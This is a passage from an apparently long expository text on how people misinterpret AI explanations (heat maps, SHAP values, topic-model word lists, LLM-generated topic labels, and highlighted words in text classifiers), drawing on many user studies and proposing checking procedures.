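After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the shaded table. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86, so people had learned something from the display, but less than they thought.

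In the moderated group, writing an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. The online group spent less time writing, 6.7 minutes on average compared with 10.9, and its ratings fell significantly only after people saw their scores. That fall is weaker evidence of the illusion, because almost anyone will rate their understanding lower after learning that they got five of eight questions wrong. The study also had no group that went through the later stages without shading. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before it saw any SHAP values, so the shading can't have caused all the overconfidence.

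Ratings measure confidence but don't show what people believed, so Chromik and colleagues had six of the moderated participants think aloud. One turned a few cases into the rule that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. Some assumed that having more dependants must always affect the prediction in the same direction, and judged the model "illogical" when it didn't. A designer could have predicted that readers would infer a general rule from a few cases and a steady trend from separate scores.

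One proposed cause of the illusion is that people often assume they know how a system works when they can name its parts. A heat map makes it easy to name a concept, because anyone can look at the highlighted region and say "beak".

### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a theory that makes numerical predictions, whereas the accounts so far don't specify which heat maps will mislead people most. They propose that people start by expecting an AI to classify a picture as they would themselves. When people see a heat map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose map looks most similar.

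For a label c, the theory is

P(c | map) ∝ P(c) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

P(c) is how strongly the reader expected, before seeing the map, that the AI would answer c. The similarity s compares the map shown with the map the reader would draw for c, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). The number λ determines how quickly belief falls as the maps become less alike.

Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill pen, and a reader gives a 70% chance that the AI will answer "toaster" and 30% that it will answer "quill". The heat map has a similarity of 0.2 with the reader's own map for a toaster and 0.8 with their map for a quill. If λ is 3, the map favours "quill" by a factor of e^(3 × 0.6), or about 6. The odds become 0.3 × 6 to 0.7, so the reader now gives "quill" about a 72% chance. (The numbers are invented.)

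To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 of which an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and their answers were used to estimate P(c). Another 46 also saw heat maps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for one label or the other, and these outlines served as the maps people would draw themselves. The only parameter left to fit was λ.

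Without heat maps, people expected the classifier to give the true label 73% of the time, although it was right about only a third of the photographs. Heat maps increased the share of people who guessed the classifier's answer from 33% to 47% when it was wrong, but reduced it slightly, from 86% to 83%, when it was right.

The theory's predictions for the photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing the classifier's answer. That figure overstates how well the part about heat maps works, because the predictions also use the answers of people who saw the same photographs without them. Removing the comparison of maps from the formula is a better test, and it made the predictions significantly worse. So did replacing the similarity measure with a plain pixel-by-pixel difference. However, the hand-drawn maps were averages from other participants, so the experiment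 doesn't show that any individual compared a heat map with their own.

Yang and colleagues measured which label people expected, not whether they thought the model had a concept. Their theory can be extended to that question, but the experiment didn't test the extension. If a birdwatcher would have circled the beak, a heat map with a bright beak gives them no reason to doubt that the model decides as they do, using the concept of a beak. A map that highlights something unexpected does give them a reason. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), an earlier experiment with 631 participants, suggests that heat maps help people see an AI as having beliefs that may conflict with their own. So a heat map can also reduce over-attribution, and the risk of over-attribution is greatest when the map matches what a sensible person would have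 marked.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people an AI's answers to questions about a passage, with various kinds of explanation. People rated highlights made by other people as more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients or another attribution method. But those who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse at the task. Half of the AI's answers were wrong by design, which favored people who distrusted it, so the correlation might disappear with a more accurate system. The researchers suggest that readers judge a highlight by whether it marks the words they consider relevant, and call this danger *explanation confirmation bias*.

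### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts are often compatible, but not if the bright spot in the goldfinch photograph moves from the beak to the branch.

| Account | Bright beak | Bright branch |
|---|---|---|
| Readers fill in missing parts | "It recognises beaks." | "It has learned where goldfinches perch." |
| Readers see an intention | "It is pointing to its evidence." | "It is giving a poor reason." |
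| Readers overrate their understanding | Confidence falls when they have to explain. | The same. |
| Readers compare the map with their own | They keep assuming it decides as they do. | They doubt that it answered "goldfinch". |

The branch is the most useful case for telling the first and last accounts apart. If people fill in missing parts, they will credit the model with some concept wherever the map is coloured. If they compare the map with their own, an odd map should make them less willing to credit the model with human concepts. Both accounts could be true, since a reader might decide that the model doesn't think like a person and still credit it with an unfamiliar concept.

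A designer could separate the two accounts by keeping the map the same and adding a caption that names the contrast case, such as "compared with a grey square". Readers should then fill in less, because the caption supplies one of the missing parts, but they should still compare the map with their own as before. None of these studies tested this.

All four accounts probably matter less for tables whose columns mean little to the reader. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict a model's answers about wine quality, income and forest cover from five columns. In a study with 20 students who thought aloud, those who saw positive and negative bars roughly added them up and chose the side with the larger total. Among those who saw only the size of each feature's importance, some recalled earlier cases with similar values, some looked for patterns in the importance scores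 alone, and some gave up and ignored the explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of these strategies and compared it with the answers of 335 people online. Their model gave those answers a higher probability than three standard machine-learning imitations did. For positive and negative bars, though, two of the imitations scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. People can add up bars without any belief about what the AI being explained understands. The researchers chose topics that people would know little about, so the result may not apply to a doctor looking at blood tests.

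### If the reader's picture works, does it matter that it is wrong?

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the model agrees with the model's later behaviour, whether or not that picture is true. People accept explanations from each other on similar terms, since nobody can inspect another person's reasoning. If someone believes that a classifier recognises beaks, and every later photograph fits that belief, it may seem pedantic to object that the classifier really responds to small orange cones.

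This is a good reply for many purposes. A person who uses the program to identify birds in one garden needs to know when it will be right, and a false picture of the program that predicts this is useful. The standard is also demanding, because a single surprising result shows that the picture needs revising.

But the reply depends on how hard someone has looked for contradictions, which Jacovi and colleagues call the *empirical budget*. They don't specify how large it should be. Someone who reads only reviews of Mexican, Indian and Thai restaurants will never see "Best fish I've ever had!", so the guess about countries will remain coherent. With a small budget, two false pictures of the program can both remain coherent and still lead to opposite decisions when the program is used in a new setting.

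A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is no substitute for checking what they understood. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that readers reach a truthful understanding only if an explanation describes the model accurately, leaves nothing important out, and either fits what they already believe or persuades them to change it. If an inaccurate explanation persuades them, they form a false belief about the model and feel that they have learned something. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the results from Pafla and colleagues are consistent with the concern.

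By the standard of coherence, the concept claim needs far more testing than the pixel claim, because it implies expectations about herons, drawings, carrots and grey beaks, none of which a single heat map tests.

### Listing the likely additions

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that a full list of what an attribution leaves out would overwhelm readers. They recommend that designers ask which missing information people are most likely to get wrong. The procedure below combines that question with the accounts above. It is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

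1. **Write one sentence that the attribution supports.** For the bird: "Replacing this patch with grey lowered the goldfinch score from 0.90 to 0.50."
2. **Complete two more sentences as a lay reader would.** "The model took this patch to be …" and "The answer would have been different if …" Write several endings for each, such as "a beak", "a goldfinch's beak" and "if the bird had a different beak".
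3. **Add endings that no reader would think of.** Include colour, texture, position and background, and for text, punctuation and capital letters.
4. **Ask a few people to mark the input before they see the attribution.** They should mark what they would use to justify the model's answer, and then what they would use for a rival answer. If the attribution looks like their marks for the model's answer, expect them to assume that the model reasons as they do.
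5. **Ask what a person who had made these marks would have been doing.** If the answer is "summarising" or "giving reasons", add the claims that go with it, for example that the marked words were enough for the decision.
6. **Ask the same people to explain how the model works and predict its next few answers.** Their explanations will contain additions that the designer missed. Record how confident they are before and after, but don't treat confidence as understanding.
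7. **For each addition, find an input on which it would fail.** For "it recognises beaks", use a grey beak and a yellow leaf. If nobody can think of such an input, the addition is too vague to test, and the display shouldn't encourage it.

The list will still be too long to print under a heat map, so it helps to start with the additions that several people made and that would change what they do next. The belief that the model recognises beaks matters little to someone sorting holiday photographs, but a buyer who plans to use the classifier on birds from another continent may be relying on it.

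## Reading word lists from topic models

A topic's word list gives readers less context than a heat map does. Heat map readers can see the photograph underneath, but the words in a topic come from thousands of documents that most readers of the list will never open.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation arrives at a list

LDA rests on a very simple story about how documents come to exist. For one article in a Civil War newspaper, the story goes like this:

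1. Choose the article's mixture of topics, say 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2.
2. For each word position, pick one of the topics at random in those proportions.
3. Pick a word at random, using that topic's word probabilities.

Suppose each word in an article has a 70% chance of coming from topic 1 and a 30% chance of coming from topic 2. If "price" has a probability of 0.04 in topic 1 and 0.01 in topic 2, the chance that any given word in the article is "price" is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031. Software can work backwards from the actual words and look for mixtures and probabilities that would have made those words likely, which makes this model useful even though nobody writes newspapers this way.

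MALLET, the free program behind most of the studies below, does this by *Gibbs sampling*. It starts by assigning every word in the collection to a random topic. Then it goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them, choosing topic k with a probability proportional to

(aₖ + α) × (wₖ + β) / (nₖ + Vβ)

Here aₖ is the number of other words in the same article that currently belong to topic k, wₖ is the number of times this word belongs to topic k elsewhere, nₖ is the total number of words in topic k, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The small constants α and β keep every probability above zero. Suppose an article has 14 other words in topic 1 and 5 in topic 2, and "price" makes up 4% of topic 1 and 1% of topic 2. Without the constants, the topics score 14 × 0.04 = 0.56 and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so "price" goes to topic 1 with a probability of about 92%. After many passes, words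 that tend to occur in the same articles mostly end up in the same topics.

The formula contains only counts and ignores word order, so "white house" and "house white" are the same to the model. A person decides how many topics there will be, and the software numbers them. Words can share a topic because they belong to one theme, but also because a newspaper routinely prints dates next to its listings.

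Readers usually label a topic from a list of 10 to 25 words, and the label often implies more than those words show. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2008 history of computational linguistics whose authors labelled one topic "Classical MT" (machine translation) and another "Statistical MT", and inferred a paradigm shift. The word list for "Classical MT" began *japanese, method, case, sentence, analysis*. The historians knew their field and may well have chosen the right label, but they didn't explain how they chose it, and their claim of a paradigm shift depends on that label.

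### Mr. Jan and the home sales

In *The Human Touch*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017) interviewed ten people who knew nothing about topic models. The researchers fitted a model with 20 topics to 7,156 *New York Times* articles from January 2007 and showed participants the top 20 words of each topic. Participants described a topic from its words alone and rated how clear the words were before opening the articles.

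One list began *art, museum, street, mr, jan, show, work, artists*. "Jan" was short for January and came after "mr" only because the list was in order of probability, but three of the ten participants thought the list was about a person called Mr. Jan. Reading neighbouring words as a phrase is reasonable, and it worked for "court case" in another list.

Another list began *city, building, street, house, mr, number, square, million, town*. One participant was unsure what it meant, then opened the articles and said, "Ah! Residential sales. I didn't expect it". Six participants then suggested adding words such as "sales", "rental" or "real estate". None of these was among the 20 words on the screen, so participants could not have found them by reading the list more carefully.

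Participants also overlooked words that didn't fit their first idea. One person interpreted a list that mixed film and book words as "summaries of new movies", while another thought the topic was books. Yet participants rated the words as fairly clear, at 7.8 out of 10 on average.

The study had only ten participants, so it can show what kinds of mistakes people make but not how common they are. The instructions may have encouraged some of these mistakes by telling participants that a program had "automatically discovered themes" in the articles. However, people who encounter topic models outside a laboratory hear similar descriptions.

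Showing people more words doesn't seem to change how confident they are in their labels. Smith, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding*, collected 3,212 labels from 589 people for 50 topics in the same newspaper articles. Average confidence stayed between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5 whether people saw 5, 10 or 20 words, and whether the words appeared as a list, a word cloud or a network. About 71% of the labels reused a word from the display, but labels that didn't could still be very good. Almost everyone who saw *open, second, final, won, williams* wrote "tennis", which takes some knowledge of Serena Williams and the U.S. Open. The same kind of background knowledge that led people to the right label here also produced Mr. Jan.

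### Where a reader starts

Hingmire and colleagues asked 36 people to explain their labels in writing. Twelve had experience with language processing and read topics from research papers in that field, 14 read topics from U.S. Senate speeches, and 10 with experience in software design read topics from programmers' questions. Each person saw five lists of 25 words, which gave 180 interpretations of 15 topics.

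The researchers conclude that readers *anchor* on a few words that stand out to them, then adjust their interpretation to fit the rest. For example, one of the Senate lists began with *freedom, religious, american, history* and had *cuba*, *war* and *cuban* further down. One reader started from the first two words and wrote "Religious Freedom in American Government", unsure whether the Cuban words belonged. Another started from the Cuban words and wrote "Spanish-American War", and found the religious words confusing. That war was in 1898, and the speeches date from 2015 to 2017. The United States restored diplomatic relations with Cuba in 2015, which seems a likelier reason for senators to mention it, but confirming this would require reading the speeches.

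Some anchors came from the news. The study took place in spring 2024, and although participants knew the dates of the speeches, some interpreted a list containing *russia*, *ukraine* and *allies* through the war that began in 2022. One chose the label "Ukraine and Russian Conflict". That label could be accurate, since Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and senators had reason to discuss it. The mistake about the date appears only in the participant's explanation, which describes the conflict as "current". Researchers who collect labels without explanations will miss mistakes like this.

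Participants also rated ten statements about each list, such as "This topic is easy to label". Agreement between their ratings was poor for one of the 15 topics (the one about freedom), moderate for seven, and at least good for the other seven. It was excellent for a list about student loans. Two people who agreed that a list was easy to label could still label it differently. The agreement figures also measure the reliability of the group's average rating, which is steadier than one person's rating, so individual readers agreed less than the figures suggest.

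The anchoring theory fits the 180 explanations well, but a single researcher interpreted all of them, and nobody has yet used the theory to predict what new readers will write.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced *word intrusion*, the best-known test of whether a topic's words make sense together. A person sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high one in another. In the list *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people would pick "apple". The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would give one in six.

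Eight people did each task. One low-scoring topic had *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis* as its top five words. Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words of documents it hadn't seen, but it did worst on word intrusion. So a good statistical fit is no reason to expect topics that people can interpret. The researchers point out that the test itself may explain part of the poor word intrusion result. Topics in that model are correlated, so an intruder may come from a closely related topic and not look out of place.

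A high score means that five words seem to belong together. People don't label the topic in this test, so it can't show whether they would agree on a label or whether that label would be right. In an example from Hingmire and colleagues, based on a survey about immigration, one topic was labelled "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and another "No prison, deportation". The two lists share five of their ten words. Anyone could spot "apple" if it were added to either list without being able to tell which list favours prison.

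Word intrusion also doesn't involve the documents, so Chang and colleagues used a second test, *topic intrusion*, that does. People saw an article's title and first few sentences along with four word lists, and had to pick the list that didn't belong. Three lists came from the article's most prominent topics and one from a topic it hardly contained. This was easy for an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. The test checks whether the lists fit the article, but people still don't have to say what a list means.

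### One list, two subjects

Even a list that everyone interprets the same way can misrepresent its topic, because it leaves out nearly all of the topic's words. Thousands of words are hard to take in at once, so in *Words Alone* Schmidt fitted a topic model to data he could plot on a map.

Schmidt used the logbooks of nineteenth-century American ships, treating each voyage as a "document" and each day's position, rounded to a tenth of a degree, as a "word". He had about 600,000 words in 11,000 documents. He fitted nine topics and, for each topic, plotted all of its positions in black and marked the ten most frequent in red. The red dots correspond to the words that a historian would normally see.

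In one topic, seven of the ten red dots were on the route between the United States and England, and Schmidt writes that he might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping". But the black dots showed that a substantial part of the topic was whaling in the Pacific, which had no red dots. This is likely because ships spend many days in the same few ports, while whaling ships move over a wide area of sea, so none of their positions there is frequent enough to reach the top ten. A historian who had noticed the connection between the two some other way might have made up a story to explain it.

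A topic's top words can also suggest one subject when the topic mixes two. Schmidt fitted 125 topics to about 3,500 articles from the literary journal *PMLA*. One topic's top words were *grant, state, twain, language, foreign, bs, teachers*, which might suggest education in the late nineteenth century. The software assigns every word in the articles to a topic, so he could split this topic's words into those published before 1959 and those published after. The list for the earlier half began *grant, state, bs, ba, teachers*, and looks like a topic about universities. The list for the later half began *twain, language, mark, clemens*, and is plainly about Mark Twain. "BS" and "BA" were the third and fourth most common words in the earlier half, but the 115th and 570th in the later half.

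A plot of this topic's share of the journal over time would have combined two subjects in one line. Another topic, which Schmidt would have labelled "Jewish fiction", changed around 1994 from James Joyce and Russian novelists to the Arab world. A reader could easily mistake that for a change in the journal's politics.

Schmidt chose the Twain topic because it was one of the worst, and he used the software's default settings. Ships' positions are an unusually hard test for a method designed for text. A random sample of his *PMLA* topics were more consistent, though some changed too. So his examples show that a coherent list can hide a second subject, but not how often this happens in a carefully fitted model.

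### Labels written by language models

Researchers now often ask a large language model to write a label for the word list. The label reads well, and the person who uses it may never think about the words.

In *A Study of Automated Topic Labeling Based on Large Language Models*, Lin (2026) compared two ways of labeling 15 LDA topics from machine-learning papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one set of labels from each topic's top ten words, and another from those words plus ten papers in which the topic was prominent. For a topic whose top words included *deep*, *layer*, *speech* and *recurrent*, the model wrote "Deep Neural Networks" from the words alone and "Neural Speech Models" when it also had the papers.

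To test the labels, Lin had Gemini sort 150 other papers into the topics using only the labels and short summaries it had written. Gemini chose the right topic for 72% of the papers with the labels from words alone and 78% with the labels from words and papers, a difference of about nine papers. Gemini both wrote and used the labels, and no people took part in the test, so the labels might work less well for a human reader.

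The labels written from words alone were identical in five runs, while those written with papers varied a little. That consistency is not a good reason to prefer the first set, because a language model can make the same guess every time it sees the same list. The model also labeled the list *accuracy, year, attention, significant, amount, stream, quality, despite, advance, become* "Performance Advances". A person might reasonably have refused to label that list, just as two participants in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted to remove topics that made no sense to them.

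Kozlowski, Pradier and Benz (2026), in *Generative AI for automatic topic labelling*, are more confident about using words alone. They gave GPT-4o and its smaller version ten keywords for each of 104 topics in biology papers, and judged the resulting labels of up to three words to be remarkably good. The topics came from BERTopic, which groups similar documents and then picks out typical words, so they are not LDA topics. But they mostly judged the labels against the same ten keywords, which can leave a topic's meaning unclear. For example, a label about carbon ecosystems could have referred to "blue carbon", the carbon stored in coastal and marine habitats, so they checked the abstracts and found that they were about forests on land.

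Language models do better when they read documents. In *ProxAnn* (2025), Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues had people and language models label a topic from 15 words and seven documents, then judge how well other documents fitted the label. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. Models newer than those studied may also guess better from words alone, but the list about home sales would still lack the word "sales".

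Another risk is that people see the machine's label before they write their own. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* that users often copied and pasted labels from a language model, which made their answers more consistent with each other. That consistency isn't evidence that the labels are right. Human review helps only if the reviewers look at more than the words. For *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), two annotators reviewed every label written by a language model, rewording some and merging overlapping topics. They aimed to make the labels match the keywords, and the label "Mr. Jan" already matches them.

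### A procedure for labelling topics

**Labelers should read documents before writing a label.** Hoyle and colleagues use a good method for this. Each person reads several documents in which the topic is prominent, writes a label, and then uses it to judge new documents, including one that hardly contains the topic. If the label doesn't help distinguish that document from the others, it needs changing. Lee and colleagues found in a pilot that people needed about five minutes to review a topic, so 50 topics would take one person a little over four hours.

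Readers can check a topic more thoroughly by printing its first hundred words instead of the first ten. They can then divide the topic's words by date, author or newspaper section and compare the most common words in each part, as Schmidt did. This matters most for topics that will appear in a chart over time.

**Several people should label each topic independently**, without seeing each other's labels or a language model's, and write down their reasons. It helps to include someone who knows the period or the subject. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the topic is bad. Hoyle and colleagues found that people's judgements of which documents fitted an LDA topic agreed much more for Wikipedia articles (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than for summaries of bills in Congress (0.31).

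It helps to rerun the model with a different random start, and then with a different number of topics. Each topic's number will have changed, but the new topics can be matched to the old ones by their words and most prominent documents. When Schmidt fitted 25 topics to the ships' logs instead of nine, several of the 25 corresponded to separate whaling grounds.

| Step | What it catches | What can still get through |
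|---|---|---|
| Read documents | Misread words such as "jan", and subjects that the list doesn't name, such as home sales | A second subject that is rare in the documents chosen |
| Look beyond the top words | Two subjects in one topic, and words that change over time | A coherent set of words with the wrong label |
| Label independently | One person's anchor, such as a recent war | A mistake that everyone shares |
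| Run the model again | Topics that depend on the random start or on the number of topics | A stable topic that everyone misinterprets |

Hingmire and colleagues suggest publishing the results as a *topic card*, which records who interpreted each topic, what they knew about the subject, what label each person gave and why, and any prompts they used with a language model. Someone who doubts a label such as "food shortages" can then check the reasons for it without refitting the model.

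## Reading highlighted words

People who see highlighted words in a sentence understand the sentence themselves, so they may assume that the model understood it too.

### A meter that added up words

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, asked people to write about a recent emotional experience while an on-screen gauge rated how positive or negative the text was. The gauge used a linear model with a fixed weight for each of 600 words, fitted to 6,249 short entries whose writers had rated their own mood. The model was not very accurate, missing the writer's own rating by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. One version of the page showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its weight, from red for negative to green for positive. Since the model only added up weights, the colours showed nearly everything about how it worked.

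The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept 74, who each used both versions. Beforehand, participants watched both versions respond to Latin filler text and guessed how accurate each would be. They expected slightly more from the version with coloured words than from the plain gauge, with average ratings of 4.57 and 4.24. After using both, 37 people preferred each version. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge said they liked it because it took the context of their writing into account. It did not use context, and its word weights were the same as the other version's. These people had seen the coloured words too, but they thought the two displays were two different systems.

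Without an attribution to look at, some people thought the model followed context, and the colours made that belief harder to keep. Springer and Whittaker's *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) describes interviews with 12 students, ten of them usable. One student found the plain gauge baffling, then saw the colours and worked out that the system "goes word by word". It had treated a passage about a best friend getting arrested as partly positive because of the words "best friend". In a later experiment, someone wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw "thrilled" marked as very positive. Another participant, quoted in Springer and Whittaker's *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), complained that "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

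That later experiment had 41 participants. Twenty-three saw only the gauge, and 18 also saw the coloured words. Participants rated how positive their own writing was and how positive the meter had judged it to be, both on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two ratings is the gap in this formula, which the researchers fitted to people's ratings of the meter's accuracy:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × colours + 1.06 × gap × colours

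Here "colours" is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the others. The formula gives these ratings, where 7 means very accurate:

| Gap between the writer's rating and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered people's opinion of the meter when its rating matched their own. That seems reasonable, since they could see that it had reached the right answer without understanding their sentences. The colours also raised people's opinion of the meter when its rating was far off, which is harder to justify, because knowing where a rating came from doesn't make it more accurate. The sample is small, and two of the standard errors in the published table don't fit the p-values beside them, so the numbers are rough.

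The colours also caused new confusion. Some students expected the gauge to follow the ratio of green to red words, and were puzzled when a mostly green paragraph got a negative rating. One eventually realised that a single word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

People could learn this much from the colours only because the model was additive. As the "not good" calculation made clear, a green "thrilled" would not show that a model ignores "not" if words interact in that model.

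### Equal colours, unequal ratings

The students at least took the colours at face value. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people in general do. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with every word shaded in some strength of red. People rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random and different for each person. If people judged importance by colour alone, two words with the same shade should have received similar ratings.

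The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings, excluding a few outliers, with a separate curve for each trait that might affect them. They repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then in English with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. In the table, F compares the variation a trait accounts for with random variation, so a larger F means clearer evidence of an effect.

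| Trait | Effect on the rating, other things equal | F in the first study | Found in German | Found with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of colour | Darker words rated higher | 728.9 | yes | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | Lower if other words are darker | 4.4 | no | yes |
| Word length | Higher up to about eight letters, then lower | 4.2 | yes | yes |
| Place in the series | Higher for later sentences | 2.1 | yes | no |
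| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | 1.8 | yes | no |
| Emotional tone | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | 1.6 | not tested | no |

Colour affected ratings far more than any other trait. Ratings shifted by roughly ten units on the model's underlying scale between the palest shade and the darkest, while each of the other traits shifted them by about one unit or less. So people mostly read the heat map correctly, and the distortions matter mainly when two words have similar colours.

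People rated longer words higher, at least up to eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Emotional tone also distorted the ratings, probably because people mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red", because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. The effect of tone did not reappear with real scores.

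Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with 60 people, who each saw 50 sentences with the ordinary colours, 50 with bar charts and 50 with adjusted colours. The bar charts showed each word's bar in a separate area, so a long word got no more ink than a short one, and the effect of word length disappeared. For the adjusted colours, the researchers used the ratings from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker. This removed the upward drift over the series but replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to fix.

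Bars look like the safer choice for a designer because adjusted colours no longer match the attribution scores, which would confuse anyone who compared the two. The adjustment also depends on ratings from one group of readers looking at one kind of text. Readers learn nothing about the model's concepts from either remedy, so someone can read the bar for "thrilled" correctly and still believe that the model understood the sentence.

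The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), 100 people each rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. The colours were random for 64 people and showed SHAP values from a fact-checking model for the other 36. With random colours, a darker neighbour in the same phrase, such as "New" beside a medium-shaded "York", tended to make a word seem more important. A darker neighbour outside the phrase tended to make it seem less important in comparison. With SHAP values, the effects came from the word on the right and could go either way. These effects were again small compared with the effect of the word's own colour, but a designer can't correct for them if their direction is unpredictable.

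The researchers question whether word-by-word colouring should continue, though they didn't test a replacement. One alternative is to give "New York" a single colour, but software would then have to calculate a new score for the phrase, for example by masking both words together.

### Why "problems" can predict praise

A reader may judge the importance of a highlighted word correctly and still be wrong about why it matters. In Amazon reviews, "problems" is evidence that a review is positive, because happy customers write "no more problems". "Fit" is evidence of a negative review of car parts, because people seldom mention the fit unless it was bad.

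Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, used a language model to pick out words whose meaning suggested the opposite of what they predicted, or gave little clue. The words came from five logistic regression classifiers, one for each product category. Each classifier was trained on 200,000 reviews and gave every word a fixed weight. The researchers then asked 300 people whether each word predicted positive or negative reviews, and in what situations a reviewer might use it that way.

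Fifty of these people got no help, and they were right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had chosen the words to be confusing, so this error rate doesn't apply to highlighted words in general. But the result shows that a word's ordinary meaning can be a useless guide to its effect on a classifier.

The other 250 people could check their guesses against the reviews the classifier had learned from. Some saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, which helped them judge the direction but not explain it. Others read 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. They gave better explanations but were not significantly better at judging the direction, perhaps because the equal numbers hid which use was more common. A third group saw common short phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems" and "problems with", and improved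 at both. The phrases and pie chart together worked best, and people found that combination more helpful and trustworthy than having no tools.

These tools explain how the word got its weight, but people can easily read too much into them. The classifier handles only single words, so it can't understand the phrase "no more problems", though someone who sees the phrase may conclude that it does. "Problems" would push the score towards positive even in "nothing but problems".

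The same tools would be less conclusive for a neural network. A count of reviews shows what a network could have learned from the word, but not whether it did, and the word's effect may vary between sentences.

### How far one score generalises

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) examined that variation directly. They start with a film review that calls a script "still memorable for some great one-liners" despite a shaky plot. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 neural language model, classified the review as positive. "Memorable" got a SHAP value of 0.48, the highest in the sentence, and "for" got −0.02. A reader could easily overgeneralize from these two scores and conclude that the model gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores filler words.

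To check a guess like this, Zhou and colleagues turn it into a rule with two parts: which words it applies to, and what range their scores should fall in. They then measure three things over many sentences:

- *Coverage* is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- *Validity* is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- *Sharpness* is the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word would fall outside the range. A rule that allows almost any score has a sharpness near zero.

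Stated as a rule, the guess from "memorable" is that words at least as positive as "memorable" have SHAP values between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6% of words and held for only 3.1% of those. The researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 for the rule to hold 90% of the time. About 71% of randomly chosen words would also fall in that range, so the widened rule shows little more than that strongly positive words rarely count against a positive rating.

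The 3.1% figure is somewhat unfair to the reader, because "memorable" had an unusually high score and few people would insist that every positive word must match it. The guess about filler words is a fairer test, but it also did badly. Only 64% of common words such as "the" and "of" scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and their scores leaned positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute this lean to the way SHAP removes words, which leaves ungrammatical sentences that the model rates more negatively. A highlighted "of" may therefore reflect the broken sentences used for comparison.

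Looking at a few more explanations didn't solve the problem. The researchers derived rules automatically from 1, 10 or 30 sentences. With 10 sentences, only one kind of rule was valid more than 80% of the time. They did better by writing nine rules by hand from 300 sentences, which took about three hours. Those rules were valid for 89% of the words in 1,910 other sentences, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

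### Editing reviews to change the output

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested what people had learned from highlighted words by having them apply it. The study gave 173 people hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake. For each review, they guessed the label, then had three minutes to try to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the text without changing what it said about the stay. They practised on 20 reviews, which most groups saw with highlights, and were then tested on ten without highlights.

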